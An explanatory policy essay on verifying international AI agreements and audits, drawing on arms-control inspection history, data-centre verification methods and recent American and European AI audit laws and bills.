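A government could prove that it isn't cheating on an arms control agreement by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that governments seldom do this because inspectors see more than they came to check. Inspections therefore have to be thorough enough that cheating is likely to be detected, without showing the inspecting state how to attack or out-arm its rival. If even the least intrusive inspection that would catch cheating is too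 dangerous for the host, the two sides can't agree, although both would save money by arming less.

In one mathematical model, distrust alone does not prevent states from reaching an agreement. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, some level of inspection would always support an agreement, however much a state could gain by cheating. Agreement becomes difficult when inspectors could also learn military secrets while checking compliance.

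Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive UN inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The suspicion had some basis, as American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. But outsiders couldn't tell whether Iraq was protecting its leader or hiding weapons, and their doubts contributed to the invasion of 2003.

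States have often avoided the problem by limiting only what they could count without entering each other's territory. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses. The great powers' most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most Soviet-American agreements covered arms that each side could monitor on its own, often by satellite.

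AI is partly suited to this approach. Satellites can probably find a large data centre because of its size and electricity use. But nobody outside can reliably tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Unlike a nuclear test, a training run doesn't send out waves that sensors abroad can detect. The evidence that would settle the matter is inside the building, alongside the models, training methods, customers' data and perhaps military work. A limit on how many chips a country has would therefore be easier to verify than a limit on what it does with them.

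### How much detection is enough

The intrusiveness of inspections also depends on what happens to a state that inspectors catch. Suppose a state gains *G* if it cheats and escapes detection, and loses *L* if inspectors catch it. If their chance of catching it is *p*, cheating doesn't pay when *pL* is at least as large as (1 − *p*)*G*, which means that

*p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose a secret training run is worth 3 units to a state if it goes undetected. If getting caught would only damage the state's reputation, a loss of 1 unit, inspectors need a 75% chance of catching the run to deter it. If a treaty would punish the state with sanctions and lost access to chips, a loss of 9 units, a 25% chance is enough.

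Now suppose the state will accept inspections with up to a 50% chance of catching a violation, because anything more intrusive would expose its military work. With the treaty penalty, the two sides can agree on any detection rate between 25% and 50%. With only reputation at stake, the inspectors need 75%, so the two sides cannot agree. Voluntary schemes usually have weak penalties, so they need the most intrusive inspections, which mistrustful states are most likely to refuse.

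Penalties also have limits. If a government believed that a secret training run could give it a decisive military lead, worth 30 units instead of 3, even the treaty penalty would deter it only if the chance of detection were at least 77%. Other states must also be willing to impose the penalty, even though sanctions would hurt their own trade.

The calculation is worse when the state chooses which sites are inspected. Suppose a country has ten large data centres and opens nine of them to inspectors, who would catch 95% of violations there. A government that meant to cheat would do it at the tenth site, where the inspectors' chance of catching it is zero, so their average chance across all ten sites, about 86%, is misleading. Spies, satellites or a whistleblower might still expose the violation, but they could have done so without the voluntary scheme.

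Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that nuclear inspections focused on the facilities that states declared had repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Each of the weapons programmes they missed came to light or ended before it produced a bomb, but Iraq came close before the 1991 Gulf War, and the shock led governments to give inspectors stronger powers. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest systems that states have widely adopted. That record is encouraging, but there have been very few known attempts at serious cheating, and a successful one might still be undetected.

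### The nuclear sites that states choose to offer

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons. Its other members must accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency that nuclear material is not going into weapons. The five have no such duty, but all of them have offered some of their civilian nuclear activities for inspection. According to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, they did so because other countries worried that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage if the five were exempt.

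The United States keeps a list of facilities eligible for IAEA inspection, which leaves out any with direct national security significance. The NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*, from the American nuclear regulator, explains that the government can add or remove facilities at will. The IAEA may choose from the list but doesn't have to. An American official accompanies the inspectors, and the government can protect any information it considers sensitive. In 2020 the list had close to 300 facilities. The IAEA had selected about 20 of them in forty years and was then inspecting one, a storage vault in South Carolina. *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, a summary from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, counts more than 700 inspections since 1981 at those twenty or so sites, so inspections do take place, but at a small share of the eligible facilities.

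Hiroshima Prefecture (2026), which publishes a yearly review of nuclear disarmament, lists the facilities under safeguards in the five states in 2024.

| State | Facilities under safeguards in 2024 |
|---|---|
| China | 2 (a power reactor and an enrichment plant) |
| France | 3 (fuel fabrication, reprocessing and enrichment) |
| Russia | 1 (storage) |
| United Kingdom | 3 (an enrichment plant and two storage sites) |
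| United States | 1 (storage) |

All five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty take part in the IAEA's voluntary safeguards scheme, but it covers only ten facilities. The IAEA concluded that nuclear material in those facilities had stayed in peaceful use or that the state had withdrawn it as its agreement allows. The scheme was never meant to find weapons, which these states may lawfully have, so a rival would learn almost nothing from it about what Russia or the United States was building. A government could similarly offer several commercial data centres for AI audits and leave out those it uses for military work.

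Binding inspections can also break down. Iran has a legal duty to accept safeguards, but in 2023 it refused entry to several inspectors. In July 2025, after Israel and the United States had attacked its nuclear sites, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. One of its conditions for resuming was respect for the safety of its facilities and scientists, which reflects the fear described in Coe and Vaynman's security requirement.

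However, when Britain, France and Germany began a process in August 2025 that restored UN sanctions on Iran a month later, they cited its failure to let inspectors return. The United States, by contrast, has an agreement that allows it to remove a facility from its list, so other states would have no breach to punish if it did.

### Declarations about biological work

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapon but has no inspectors. It opened for signature in 1972 and now has 189 member states. In 1986, as a confidence-building measure, its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons work.

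Participation has grown slowly. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 declarations in 2023 and 113 in 2024, a record but only 60% of members. By 12 September 2025, 108 states had submitted that year's declaration, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit has a staff of four and no power to check what states submit.

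Higher participation would not solve the main problem. CBW Events reports broad agreement that the declarations contain too little detail to show whether a state is complying. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also cites doubts about their accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access to many of them. The Soviet Union belonged to the convention from the start but ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. Its declarations in the late 1980s did not reveal the programme, which Russia's president admitted in 1992.

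In 1995 member states began negotiating a verification protocol that would have made declarations compulsory, sent inspectors to declared sites, allowed investigations of suspected violations and created an organisation to carry out the inspections and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would do little to catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it thought the protocol would provide too little transparency while putting security at too much risk. Other governments, including several American allies, thought an imperfect protocol was better than none, but the negotiations collapsed.

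The trade-off is especially severe in biology. A weapons laboratory can be small and its equipment has peaceful uses, so inspectors would have to examine many sites closely, including those of companies with valuable secrets. In 2022 members set up a new working group to consider legally binding measures, among other things. It was still discussing a draft in August 2025 and can adopt its report only by consensus. Members disagree about whether to try more voluntary steps first. Some think these steps would help test ideas for verification, while others think they would distract from it.

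Verification between states looks more promising for the training of large models than for what people later do with them. Training a frontier model is more like making nuclear fuel than running a biological laboratory, because it takes thousands of specialised chips that come from only a few factories. Using a finished model is closer to running a biological laboratory, because someone with a copy can run it on far less equipment, in a place that no inspector knows about.

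### What inspectors could check in a data centre

Researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors could verify a limit on AI training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work is what the operator says it is, and make sure that nobody is using a large number of chips for undeclared work.

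1. **Find the chips.** Each government declares its data centres. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody moves them.
2. **Record the work.** The operator keeps a log of what each group of chips did. Security features in the chips could produce the records, or separate devices could copy the data passing between chips or measure how much power they use.
3. **Repeat a sample.** Inspectors choose some of the logged work at random, run it again on computers that both sides trust, and see whether the results match.
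4. **Add up the time.** Inspectors check that the chips didn't have enough unexplained time for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days. If the operator accounts for 7 million, the inspectors need to show only that the remaining 200,000 are too few for a forbidden run. They can check the operator's log with a fairly small sample. If 1% of the entries are falsified, and rerunning a false entry always exposes it, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry.

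Checks would be harder in practice. The same computation can give slightly different results when repeated, so inspectors would need to know how large a difference can arise without cheating. An operator could also design fake data that passes the test. These checks also don't help if the government has a hidden data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret buildings, partly because developers may be able to train one model across many small sites.

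A chip could help show where it is by answering signals from servers around the world. A fast reply would prove that the chip was near the server, since no signal travels faster than light. Inspectors could then track the chip without entering the building. But anyone who extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies could fake them from somewhere else.

Scher and Thiergart also favour a method that reveals very little about what the chips are computing. Inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still answer users' questions, but it couldn't transfer data fast enough for training across many such groups. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but not the code. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*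 (2025) would require states that join to accept limits of this kind, along with continuous checks on chip use and repeated runs of declared work.

People can also expose cheating. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies as three of their six layers of verification, because each could provide evidence if the others failed. None of the three needs new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain. It depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and a government might punish anyone who spoke to a foreign inspector.

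### Testing a model without seeing it

Other methods try to weaken the trade-off by letting inspectors confirm a claim without learning anything else. Suppose China wants to check that an American model can't help design a biological weapon. The Americans won't hand over the model, and the Chinese won't hand over their test because the questions contain dangerous knowledge and the Americans could train the model to pass.

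Using confidential computing, which some AI chips already support, the two sides could load the model and the test into a protected part of a computer that runs only code both have approved and releases only the score. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit. They inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks companies and oversight bodies could use this approach widely now.

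The partners in the demonstration wanted it to succeed. Harack warns that confidential computing was not designed to resist a great power, and that relying on it would be unwise if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger version. While a state trained a model, its computers would produce a digital fingerprint of the data. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but would stop matching if anyone changed them. Later the state would bring the data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversaw. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the fingerprint, run the agreed test and release only the result.

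Both sides would have to trust the neutral centre's hardware. To build that trust, one government could supply twenty identical machines, and the other could choose at random which to install, then take the rest apart. The fingerprints would also have to come from equipment that the state being checked couldn't tamper with, so some of the verification has to take place in its own data centres.

Even perfect secrecy and perfect fingerprints would not show that the test was a good one. Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of evaluation is still at an early stage, so states may be unable to verify many of the properties that matter most. Baker and colleagues similarly note that inspectors might prove a training run stayed under a limit on computing power, but someone still has to show that models under the limit are safe. If developers learned to train an equally capable model with a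 tenth of the computing power, the same limit would allow models much more dangerous than before.

### How close these methods are to use

Harack and colleagues estimated which kinds of agreement states could already verify and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
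| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The American and Chinese promise belongs in the fourth row. The forecast for that row is fairly optimistic, even though the team assumed that developers could train models across many small sites, that training methods would improve quickly and that military agencies would use AI for secret work. But the five years begin when governments start a serious effort, and the estimate depends on their willingness to install the equipment.

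Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of research. They think inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, and that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on security processor in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. They also point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. Relying on access makes the political problem harder, though, because better technology is valuable mainly for letting inspectors see less.

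Baker and colleagues give the most specific list of what is missing. Engineers still have to design or identify devices for copying network data and measuring power, build enclosures that show when someone has opened them, and set up small computer clusters that both sides can secure. They also need software that can distinguish a true record from a convincing fake. Independent teams should then try to defeat all of it. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the chip-based checks until much of this work is done.

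The three sets of estimates come from overlapping teams. Scher is also an author of Harack and colleagues' report, and AVERI's Brundage is an author of both that report and Baker and colleagues' paper. Agreement among the estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the teams were separate. The engineering claims will be more convincing once people hired to defeat the verification methods have tried and failed.

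### Whose auditor would a rival believe?

If an American company hired an American auditor under the Accord, and the auditor truthfully reported that the company had done no forbidden training, the Chinese government would still have good reason to doubt the report. Even an audit at AAL-4, the treaty grade, would rule out deception only by the company. A foreign government also has to rule out deception by the auditor and the auditor's own government. The American government might order the auditor to keep a finding secret, or it might move a sensitive project to a site the auditor never visits.

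Beijing might still learn something from the report. If the auditor published its evidence, foreign experts could examine it, and a false report would require many people to keep quiet. An auditor's unfavorable findings about a company from its own country would generally be easier to believe than favorable ones, unless the country wanted to seem further ahead than it was. But companies are most reluctant to let auditors publish evidence, and accepting a report with the key passages missing requires more trust from a rival government than from domestic readers.

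A Chinese auditor would resolve Beijing's concerns, but Washington would suspect it of spying. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial inspections of data centres to check whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. These inspections might cover only randomly chosen chips or racks. The paper lists three obstacles to including China: general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese objections to American controls on chip exports, and Western fears of Chinese espionage.

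Neutral auditors from a third country or an international agency would have less reason to favour either side, which would help a rival believe their report. They would be hard to find, because much of the expertise is in American and Chinese companies, and an expert who had recently left one might not seem neutral. Neutrality also does little to protect the host's secrets, and both governments would worry that the other had recruited someone on the team, as the United States did in Iraq.

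Joint inspection requires less trust because each government relies on its own inspectors. Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991 through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear facilities. The IAEA also inspects both countries. Hiroshima Prefecture reports that the joint agency is now involved in talks about Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine, where inspectors must account for the fuel without learning how the submarine works. However, the two countries had begun to reconcile before they created the agency, and neither had a nuclear arsenal to protect.

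A joint American and Chinese team could apply the same principle to the equipment in a neutral data centre, with each side examining every machine and approving every line of code. Private auditors could contribute experts and methods. Neither government would have to trust the other's auditors if both could check the results themselves.

Political conditions would still determine whether either government agreed. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that adversaries sometimes accept arms control when domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, makes each less certain how the other will behave. States that had expected to be deceived may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. These conditions might not last for the years it would take to develop the equipment.

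Without a treaty, either government could also send the joint team home at any time. It might do so because it had started a forbidden training run, or because it had moved secret military work into the building. The other government would have to guess which, as governments did when Iraq kept inspectors out. Under a treaty, it could treat the expulsion itself as a violation and respond without knowing the reason.

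## Whether voluntary practice leads to binding rules

Supporters of voluntary AI audits often hope that a law or treaty will later make them compulsory, so that developers and governments can no longer refuse them. Critics fear that voluntary audits will replace such a law. Binding rules did follow voluntary checks in two older cases, company accounts and nuclear testing. The voluntary checks seem to have influenced the content of the rules more than whether governments adopted them.

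### What a precedent can supply and what it can spoil

Suppose a legislature wants every frontier developer to show an auditor the original logs of its safety tests. If no developer has ever done this, legislators can't tell how long it takes, who is competent to do it, or whether it would expose trade secrets. If three companies have done it for two years, legislators can ask them. But if those companies had instead shown their auditors only a summary, everyone with experience might testify that a summary is the practical choice, and the law might then require only a summary.

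| What voluntary practice produces | How it can help a later law | How it can harm one |
|---|---|---|
| Tested methods | Legislators can require something auditors know how to do | A weak method becomes the legal minimum |
| Trained staff | There are enough auditors when the duty begins | Auditors have learned to keep clients happy |
| Terms of access | Companies can't easily call them impossible | Shallow access comes to seem normal |
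| Written standards | A statute can adopt them | The companies that must follow them wrote them |
| Political support | Companies that pay for audits want rivals to pay too | Opponents argue that the problem is already solved |

A law that follows a voluntary scheme may have had other causes. The evidence that the scheme influenced the law is stronger if lawmakers used something from the scheme and the law would probably have come later or looked different without it.

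### American company accounts before 1933

In the 1920s no federal law required American companies in general to have their accounts audited, but most large ones did. Benston (1973) found that certified public accountants audited 82% of the companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926 and 94% by 1934. The percentage was probably lower among smaller companies that traded elsewhere. Lenders and investors wanted audits, and in January 1933 the exchange announced that companies applying for a listing would soon have to supply audited accounts.

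These audits had much the same weaknesses as voluntary AI audits. A company's managers hired the auditor and largely decided how much the auditor would check. Companies could also leave important figures out of their published accounts, and about 38% of those in Benston's main sample did not disclose their sales. A careless auditor had little to fear from investors. In 1931 New York's highest court ruled, in *Ultramares v. Touche*, that a lender who had relied on badly audited accounts could not sue the auditors for ordinary negligence.

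The Securities Act of 1933 required companies offering new securities to the public to file accounts certified by an independent accountant. If those accounts contained an important falsehood, investors could sue the accountant, who had to prove that they had investigated properly. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and required listed companies to file regular reports. The SEC could decide what the accounts had to show and require an independent accountant to certify them. The two laws extended audits to companies that had avoided them and gave investors and the SEC some power over the auditors.

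The existing accounting profession influenced who would audit companies under the 1933 securities law. At hearings on the bill, senators considered using government auditors. Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of certified public accountants, argued for private ones. Congress gave the job to private accountants, which it could hardly have done if there had been none. But the pressure for a law came mainly from the 1929 crash and the losses that followed, so Congress would probably have passed some securities law even without an existing profession.

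The laws also left weak auditing methods in place. In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets claimed by the drug company McKesson & Robbins did not exist. Its auditors had not inspected the stock in its warehouses or asked its customers to confirm what they owed, because customary practice required neither check. The profession made both checks standard in 1939. Accountants continued to write the auditing standards for listed companies until Congress created an oversight board after the Enron scandal, more than sixty years later.

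Benston doubted that the 1934 law had achieved much. He compared the share prices of companies that already disclosed their sales with those of companies that the law forced to start disclosing them, and found no measurable benefit to investors. Other economists disputed his methods. If he was right, voluntary disclosure had already provided most of the benefit on the largest exchange, which would support the view that voluntary audits can be enough. His test could not show how many frauds the law prevented.

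### Seismometers at nuclear test sites

In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The agreement let scientists from each country install seismometers near the other's main nuclear test site, in Kazakhstan and Nevada. The American government was not a party to it. By July an American team was recording in Kazakhstan, in a region that had been closed to foreigners. The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests the year before, so at first the instruments could help confirm that it was not testing.

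The measurements were useful because the two governments disagreed about Soviet compliance with a 1974 treaty. The treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the magnitude of the waves it produces, using a formula like

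*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* depend partly on the local rock. Waves travel more efficiently through the rock under the Soviet site than through the rock under Nevada. Suppose *b* is 0.75 and the Soviet rock adds 0.3 to the magnitude. An analyst who used the Nevada value of *a* would overestimate the yield by a factor of about 2.5, so a lawful test of 100 kilotons would look like a violation of 250. Measurements close to the site helped seismologists correct this kind of error.

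The arrangement still depended on Soviet consent. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. Later that year the scientists recorded chemical explosions of known size, which gave them another way to calibrate their estimates.

Official talks on nuclear testing began in November 1987 and led to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Their main method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed showed how powerful the explosion was. Both sides also recorded seismic waves.

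On 1 June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol to the 1974 treaty. It let each side inspect the site of any test by the other with a planned yield above 35 kilotons. For tests above 50 kilotons, each side could also measure the yield on site and record the test at designated seismic stations on the other's territory. The treaty and protocol came into force that December.

The official experiment clearly influenced the protocol, since the governments designed it to help settle how they would verify the treaty, and the protocol uses the methods they tried. The private project's influence is less certain. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits scientists who worked across borders with helping to change Soviet policy. The project also weakened the common argument that Moscow would never let American instruments near a secret site.

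Still, the official experiment had separate origins. In March 1986, two months before the private agreement, President Reagan invited Soviet experts to Nevada to see the cable method. The Soviet Union also accepted inspections of military exercises later that year and of missile sites in 1987, though neither field had had a comparable private trial. The private project probably made the official steps easier and improved the seismic estimates, but something like the protocol could well have happened without it. The protocol also did not establish the complete test ban that NRDC wanted.

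Years of voluntary practice don't always lead to binding rules. States agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations about biological work, but their negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001.

### How AI companies' promises entered the law

The first federal attempt to turn AI companies' voluntary testing into a duty didn't last. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from the companies in 2023, and that October an executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

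State legislators have had more lasting success in requiring safety frameworks like those that companies promised in Seoul. Several companies had already published frameworks when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law's findings acknowledge this voluntary practice but call the resulting disclosures inconsistent. Since January 2026, the law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and generally requires incident reports within 72 hours.

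Neither law requires an audit. Under SB 53 a developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it can truthfully say that it uses none. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring yearly audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030. The practice that many companies had already adopted became law sooner than audits, which few had accepted.

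Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. Companies that don't sign must still evaluate such models under the AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

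The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes new laws in Illinois, California and Virginia as groundwork for an auditing system. The coalition, an advocacy group, commented on the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones. Only the Illinois law requires frontier developers to be audited.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on outside scrutiny |
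|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Published in July 2025; voluntary to sign | Signatories use outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with two exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers disclose how they use outside evaluators |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar disclosure, with no compulsory audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 at the earliest | Large frontier developers have a yearly independent audit |
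| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | A state agency convenes groups to set standards and procedures for auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Auditors must register before they offer or conduct an AI audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 | A state commission studies how to license auditors and recommends a bill |

California's registration rule could affect even voluntary audits. Most signatories of the Accord have their headquarters in California, so auditors they hire to work there may have to register once the registry is running. Registration alone doesn't prove competence, so the standards under SB 813 will matter. Virginia is at the earliest stage, and its legislature might consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

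California has also made audits compulsory where the harm is easier for the public to see. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a law requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to have outside audits of child safety.

Like the American securities laws, the Illinois law tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards and "best practices", few of which exist yet for frontier AI. The audits that companies arrange voluntarily in 2026 and 2027 will help decide what counts as generally accepted. If those audits are thorough, a company will find it hard to defend a superficial one in 2028. If they mostly consist of reading the developer's own summaries, Illinois could repeat the mistake behind the McKesson & Robbins case by making audits compulsory while leaving their weakest methods in place.

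### Two drafts for a federal law

The most detailed federal plan for compulsory audits is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would cover developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

1. CAISI licenses private auditors that can show they are independent of the AI industry and have adequate methods. It must revoke a licence if, for example, the methods become obsolete.
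2. Within a year of the law's enactment, and twice a year after that, each developer has a licensed auditor check whether it follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough.
3. The developer gives the auditor the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The developer can set narrow confidentiality rules, but the auditor must report any significant limit on its work.
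4. The auditor sends its report to CAISI. Within thirty days the developer sends CAISI a summary of the findings and its planned fixes, with the auditor's signed opinion on whether the fixes are adequate.
5. If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the auditor must tell CAISI within seven days.

This would remove the company's power to refuse an audit and most of its power to limit access. A developer that failed to hire an auditor or withheld records could owe up to $1 million per day of violation. The auditor would also judge the framework itself, while the Accord's auditors need only check whether a company's controls work as intended.

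The standard for that judgement is loose. A developer passes if its safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, a tenth of the benefits, so the model could pass easily. Many people would consider a 1% chance of such a disaster unacceptable, particularly if the benefits went mostly to others.

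The developer would also still choose and pay its auditor, though it could choose only a licensed one. The draft lists no penalty for a developer that honestly reports its auditor's recommendations and then ignores them, although CAISI could write rules that make some corrections compulsory. The public might learn less than it did from METR's work at Anthropic, because the draft doesn't require anyone to publish the audit report and exempts the copy sent to CAISI from freedom of information requests.

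The 1933 Act let investors sue careless accountants, whereas the draft would protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had audited, unless the auditors' wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection might attract auditors to a market that has too few, since one disaster could otherwise bankrupt any of them. But auditors would also have less to lose by being lenient, so most of the deterrent would have to come from the threat of losing their licences.

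The audit duty would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Developers would have up to a year before their first audit, so the system would run for only about two years. During those three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The draft counts the safety decisions a developer makes before release as part of development, so it would probably suspend at least some of the requirements Illinois wants auditors to examine.

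Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) notes that civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labour groups criticised this override of state laws. One safety group objected that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision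 was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Anthropic's bill illustrates how a voluntary scheme can both help and harm the making of binding rules. Anthropic has experience with outside evaluators and wants a federal law, which gives legislators some political support and practical knowledge. But it would have to follow the rules it was drafting, and a bill without licences would leave it freer to choose its evaluator.

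### Whether pledges take the place of law

Companies can have a sound business reason to offer just enough voluntary action to prevent a law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out the logic in a 2000 paper on pollution. Campaigners will press for a law only if they expect to gain more than the campaign costs. In a simplified version, they campaign when

*p*(*B* − *v*) > *k*

where *B* is the benefit of the law, *v* is the benefit that voluntary action already provides, *p* is the campaign's chance of success, and *k* is its cost. Suppose a law is worth 10 units to the public, a campaign costs 3, and its chance of success is 50%. The companies can stop the campaign by providing 4 units voluntarily. If a serious accident raised the chance of success to 90%, they would have to provide about 6.7.

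The paper also found that toxic pollution fell faster in American states where environmental groups had more members, which fits the idea that companies respond to the threat of regulation. In this model a pledge can replace a law and still do some good, because the public gets 4 units without paying for a campaign. But if outsiders can't check an audit, companies could prevent a law just as well with a pledge that is worth 1 unit but looks as if it is worth 4.

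The Accord might seem to be a case of this, because a bill for mandatory reviews failed in the Senate on the day the companies signed. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the bill that day and that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the commerce committee, objected. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

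Warner sought unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The result doesn't show how a majority would have voted. Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and said a federal law should also deal with the variety of state laws. Roll Call's account of his reasons doesn't include the Accord, whose text the White House released later that day.

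Legislation had also stalled before the companies signed. Two weeks earlier, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the November elections as "essentially shut". Around the same time, senators used the same procedure to block a Republican bill for an AI "kill switch", according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (2026). Early on the morning of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz's negotiations with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill.

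Those negotiations concerned a demanding bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. On the day of the Accord, Cruz said he was still working on a bill.

The better evidence for displacement comes from the House. Outside the White House that day, Speaker Mike Johnson resisted calls for regulation and did not commit to any legislation. Asked about the way forward, he praised the companies' "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. Johnson may have opposed regulation anyway, but he used the Accord as critics had predicted, to answer people who wanted a law.

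Other lawmakers reacted differently. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, thought that learning which self-imposed rules the industry could work with, perhaps with some form of certification, could help start the legislative process. The Democrat Brian Schatz asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves when they could maximise shareholder profit instead. Senator Mark Warner promised to keep pushing the bill. The government's earlier voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release had not satisfied him either. In August, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from his office, announced a letter from five Democratic senators demanding answers about the scheme. The bill that followed would have made access before release compulsory and extended it from at most 30 days to at least 45.

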